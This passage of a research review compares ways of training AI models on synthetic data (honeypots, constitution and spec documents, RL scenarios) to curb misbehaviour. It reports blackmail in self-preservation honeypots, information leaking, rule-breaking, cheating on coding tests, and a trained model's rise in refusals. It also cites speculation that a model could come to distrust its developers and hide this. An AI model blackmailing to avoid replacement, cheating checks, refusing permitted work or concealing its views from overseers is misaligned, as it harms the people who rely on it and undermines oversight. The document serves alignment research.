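| Honeypots, refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set performed as well as the larger honeypot set with about 1/28 as many tokens. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. There is a similar pattern in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments with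 Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

### Better reasons or more varied requests?

To make the advice set, Claude wrote requests based on different parts of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reviewed each request and rewrote it to be more realistic, for instance by no longer having users introduce themselves by name. It drafted a response to each request, under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the response while referring to the relevant section.

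Kutasov and colleagues tested the two rewriting steps by leaving out one at a time. When they didn't rewrite the requests, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result. When they didn't rewrite the responses, it was 19%, barely better than with no training.

The content of the responses therefore mattered much more here than the polish of the requests. Variety in the requests may still matter, because even without the rewriting they covered many principles and kinds of situation, and the researchers never tested a set with only a few plots. The full method's result on the honeypots was also so close to zero that any further benefit from better requests would have been hard to detect.

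The ablation also complicates the comparison between advice and honeypots. Training on honeypot responses that were written with added instructions, but not rewritten, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Training on advice responses from the same stage reduced it only to 19%, though with about a tenth as many tokens. The advice set's efficiency therefore seems to come largely from rewriting the responses. To measure how much the change of situation contributed, the researchers would need to rewrite the honeypot responses in the same way and compare sets of equal size.

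A small experiment supports the idea that stating a reason helps a behaviour generalise, but it also gave a puzzling result. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a Qwen model to box its answers to maths questions, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when every training response began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}".

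However, the rate was still 62.5% when the opening sentence only mentioned that the question came from a larger set of problems. Other irrelevant sentences gave lower rates, down to 21.5%. The researchers have no explanation. The model may have learned to begin every response with the sentence, and then added a box because a box had always followed that sentence in training. In that case, the behaviour would have generalised to new subjects because of a surface pattern. Crediting an improvement to the reasons in the data therefore requires a comparison with equally regular text that gives no reason.

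Synthetic responses can also pass on unwanted traits even when every action in them is harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training on harmless synthetic records of agents at work raised a model's rate of leaking information from 4.6% to 11.0% when Claude wrote the records, and to 15.5% when Gemini wrote them. Claude and Gemini received the same instructions and tasks.

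### Stories, documents and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents before chat training. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. To keep the documents varied, Claude listed about 100 types, then divided them into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each. The instructions banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah.

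Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had not merely memorised it. But the models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and their own, so they had not fully adopted the character described in the documents.

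The improvement lasted through further RL. The researchers gave the same RL, aimed at harmlessness, to four versions of a smaller Claude model. Three of them had trained on the constitution documents, and those three stayed ahead of the fourth. This is promising, but the RL rewarded behaviour that the documents also encouraged.

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the setting of the RL tasks. The original tasks were chats with a short system prompt or none, in which a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into complying. For some tasks, the researchers added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful, but left the user's message unchanged. Mixing in these versions made the honeypot scores improve slightly but significantly faster during training.

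If safety examples never mention tools, a model can learn to be careful only when it has none. Adding unused tools to the examples breaks that link. In the experiment, the tools and system prompts changed together, so we can't tell which helped.

### Documents written from the test questions

Before Anthropic published these results, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether documents about AI affect how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. Their test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety.

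For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar scenarios. These included news reports, research papers and science fiction. In one set the AI chose the aligned action, and in the other it chose the misaligned one. Either set made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action before any chat training:

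| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the aligned documents persisted after chat training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them from the start.

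The improvement on textbook questions shows that the models had not just memorised answers. But a single model wrote both groups of questions, in the same two-choice format and about the same kinds of risk. A commenter on the *Alignment Pretraining* post was surprised that more general positive material about AI had not worked better, and guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues note that two-choice questions are a simple measure, that their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools, and that their post-training included no RL on reasoning tasks.

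### The same documents after reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that addressed these limitations. The researchers took three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, leaving out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

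As expected, of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on Tice and colleagues' questions and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on tests less like the documents. Seven chat evaluations included conversations selected from real ChatGPT use because they tended to bring out deception. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on five of the seven. The aligned documents gave better results on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned ones on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs. The average scores of the three models did not differ significantly in tests of agents, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

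On the chat evaluations, models trained on either set of documents scored at least as well as models trained on none. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment may have made the subject more prominent in the models, whatever the AIs in the documents chose to do. This would be another case of a model learning the topic its synthetic data share instead of the lesson they were meant to teach. This training stage included no ordinary text, which may have made that more likely.

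### Teaching the principles before the examples

Two months later, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Model Spec Midtraining* from combining documents with examples of the desired behaviour. They first trained the model on documents discussing a model specification, or spec, which sets out how a model should behave and why. They then trained it on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

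They first showed that the documents can determine what a model learns from examples that fit more than one value. They wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a liking for affordable things in one and for American things in the other. They then trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each on documents about a different spec, followed by the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

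The researchers then tried to reduce misbehaviour in honeypots where an email agent learns that it may be replaced. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training conversations were single exchanges without tools. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
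| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Adding 41 million tokens of documents also let the models reach a similar result with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included written reasoning. On Qwen3, however, this advantage disappeared when there were enough conversations with written reasoning, because misbehaviour was then close to zero with or without the documents.

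In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared a spec that only listed five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Since the extra rules also helped, the result does not show that explanations can replace them.

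The training data was very different in form from the test, but the spec dealt directly with self-preservation, which the honeypots test. The experiment therefore shows that principles learned from documents and short conversations can carry over to an agent with tools, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that the spec does not discuss.

### When a few examples point the other way

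Documents may have much less influence when later training data conflict with them even slightly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that followed a charter with rules about qualifications and fair allocation, and another described dispatchers that minimised cost. After training on about 190 million tokens of documents, the models trained on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on assignments where the motives led to different choices.

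| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents had the effect Li and colleagues would predict. Replacing just 164 of these examples with ones that favoured the other motive undid most of the effect for the charter and half of it for profit.

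These few examples could matter because, like the counterexamples discussed earlier, they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and they all favoured the same one.

The model that had largely stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Similarly, Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that synthetic documents could change what a model said it believed without producing the intended change in how it generalised from later RL.

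The documents also had a weaker effect on rules that the examples did not demonstrate. The fine-tuning examples in this experiment clearly favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. Training on charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents only described those two rules instead of showing dispatchers applying them.

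The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of later training. With another model, they made a difference of 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but only 8% after RL on the same assignments without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a fictional setting, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

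### Rewarding good behaviour during RL

Developers can also use synthetic scenarios in RL itself and reward good judgement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that each tested a trait in a domain, along with criteria for judging the response. In one, a user wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor.

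These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the dataset, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its scores were statistically significantly higher on 30 evaluations and significantly lower on three.

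To test how far the training carried over, the researchers ran a version in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. This version improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating. Training without any conversations about health or science also improved results on health evaluations.

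As in Anthropic's ablations, giving a model varied scenarios in which to show good judgement was not enough. In this experiment, whether it learned to do so depended on the reward. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the chosen traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the original reward improved on seven.

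Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

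The gains also extended to real use but were smaller. The model did better on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real users, by an average of 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to behave well in artificial-looking tests. The evaluations may still depend on a few common traits, such as honesty, which would make them less different from the training data than they appear. The researchers acknowledge this and regard it as part of their hypothesis.

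### Why the results differ

The studies of synthetic documents differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Documents | Later training | Result on dissimilar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution, and stories about good AIs | General chat, sometimes followed by RL for harmlessness | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and gains lasted through RL |
| Li and colleagues | A spec about self-preservation | Conversations that followed the spec | Misbehaviour fell to 5% and 7% |
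| OpenAI | AIs making good choices in scenarios | Reasoning tasks, with no safety training | No consistent difference |
| Baines and colleagues | Rules for an invented job | Examples of the job | Strong effect, but easily reversed |

The amount of text can't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI used about eight times as many document tokens as Li and colleagues. The timing probably doesn't either, because Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training worked nearly as well as those added throughout.

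The later training is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples that supported the same principles, and neither stage did nearly as well alone. In Anthropic's experiment, the later RL rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, which did not reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a model trained on Li and colleagues' conversations could lose the aligned behaviour, while keeping its other abilities, after further fine-tuning on unrelated, benign data. The behaviour survived better in models that had trained on the documents before the conversations.

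The content of the documents may matter too. The documents from Tice and colleagues describe an AI choosing between two actions in a particular scenario, including its reasons for rejecting the alternative. But the documents about the constitution and the spec discuss principles that apply to many situations, and a model could use those principles in a scenario that no document describes.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. The blackmail scenario was the only chat evaluation on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly beat the misaligned ones, and much of the positive evidence from the other studies comes from blackmail and similar honeypots. Li and colleagues might have found more mixed results with OpenAI's full set of tests. Google DeepMind used several dissimilar tests in its Gemini experiments and found that midtraining helped on most of them, but only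 after weeks of unsuccessful attempts.

Model size is harder to rule out because no two of these studies used the same model. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on each set of documents, then put every copy through both safety training and reasoning training, and give them all the same tests.

### Training on a wider range of decisions

If models generalise poorly to decisions unlike those in their training, developers could add more such decisions to the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for this and distinguishes varying the decisions a model has to make from varying the contexts in which it makes them.

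The distinction between structural diversity and surface variety also applies to ethical choices. The post illustrates it with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the network sees only forks with three to five tines, photographing them in more kinds of light won't prepare it for one with two. Similarly, a thousand different chats about small tasks may not prepare a model for a user who argues convincingly that it should copy itself outside its developer's control, or for discovering that it could influence people to run the world differently. The post proposes generating scenarios around such decisions and varying their length, details and setting.

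The experiments give some support to both kinds of variation. Anthropic changed only the context, by adding tools that went unused, and this helped a little. In the experiments by Baines and colleagues, documents that gave rules without examples had a weak effect, which suggests that developers should demonstrate as many important decisions as they can. But the model trained only on health conversations improved in coding and other areas, so not every kind of decision needs its own examples.

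The post also describes a risk in training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. Suppose most of a model's training rewards it for seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to describe itself as a helpful assistant that would never seek power. A model that reasons well might later notice the conflict and decide that the description was wrong. More scenarios like those in the final stage would not resolve this, because the description would still conflict with the rest of the training.

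### Could a model recognise the documents as synthetic?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a related worry about documents that show AIs behaving well. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, so a capable model might recognise these documents as fabricated, for example because no other text refers to the events in them. The post speculates that the model could then come to resemble a familiar fictional character, the child who rebels after discovering that its parents have lied about the world. It might distrust its developers and hide this from them.

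One commenter pointed out that there is no empirical evidence for this, and cited a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well a model learned from it. The commenter also suggested telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. Another commenter doubted that a model would single out alignment documents, since developers use synthetic text for many other purposes.

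The post's author agreed that openness would be an easy precaution, but noted that the 2025 study used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. The 2025 study also found that false beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and a more capable model might find more contradictions. The author knew of no good study of how synthetic text at the larger scale affects a model's beliefs.
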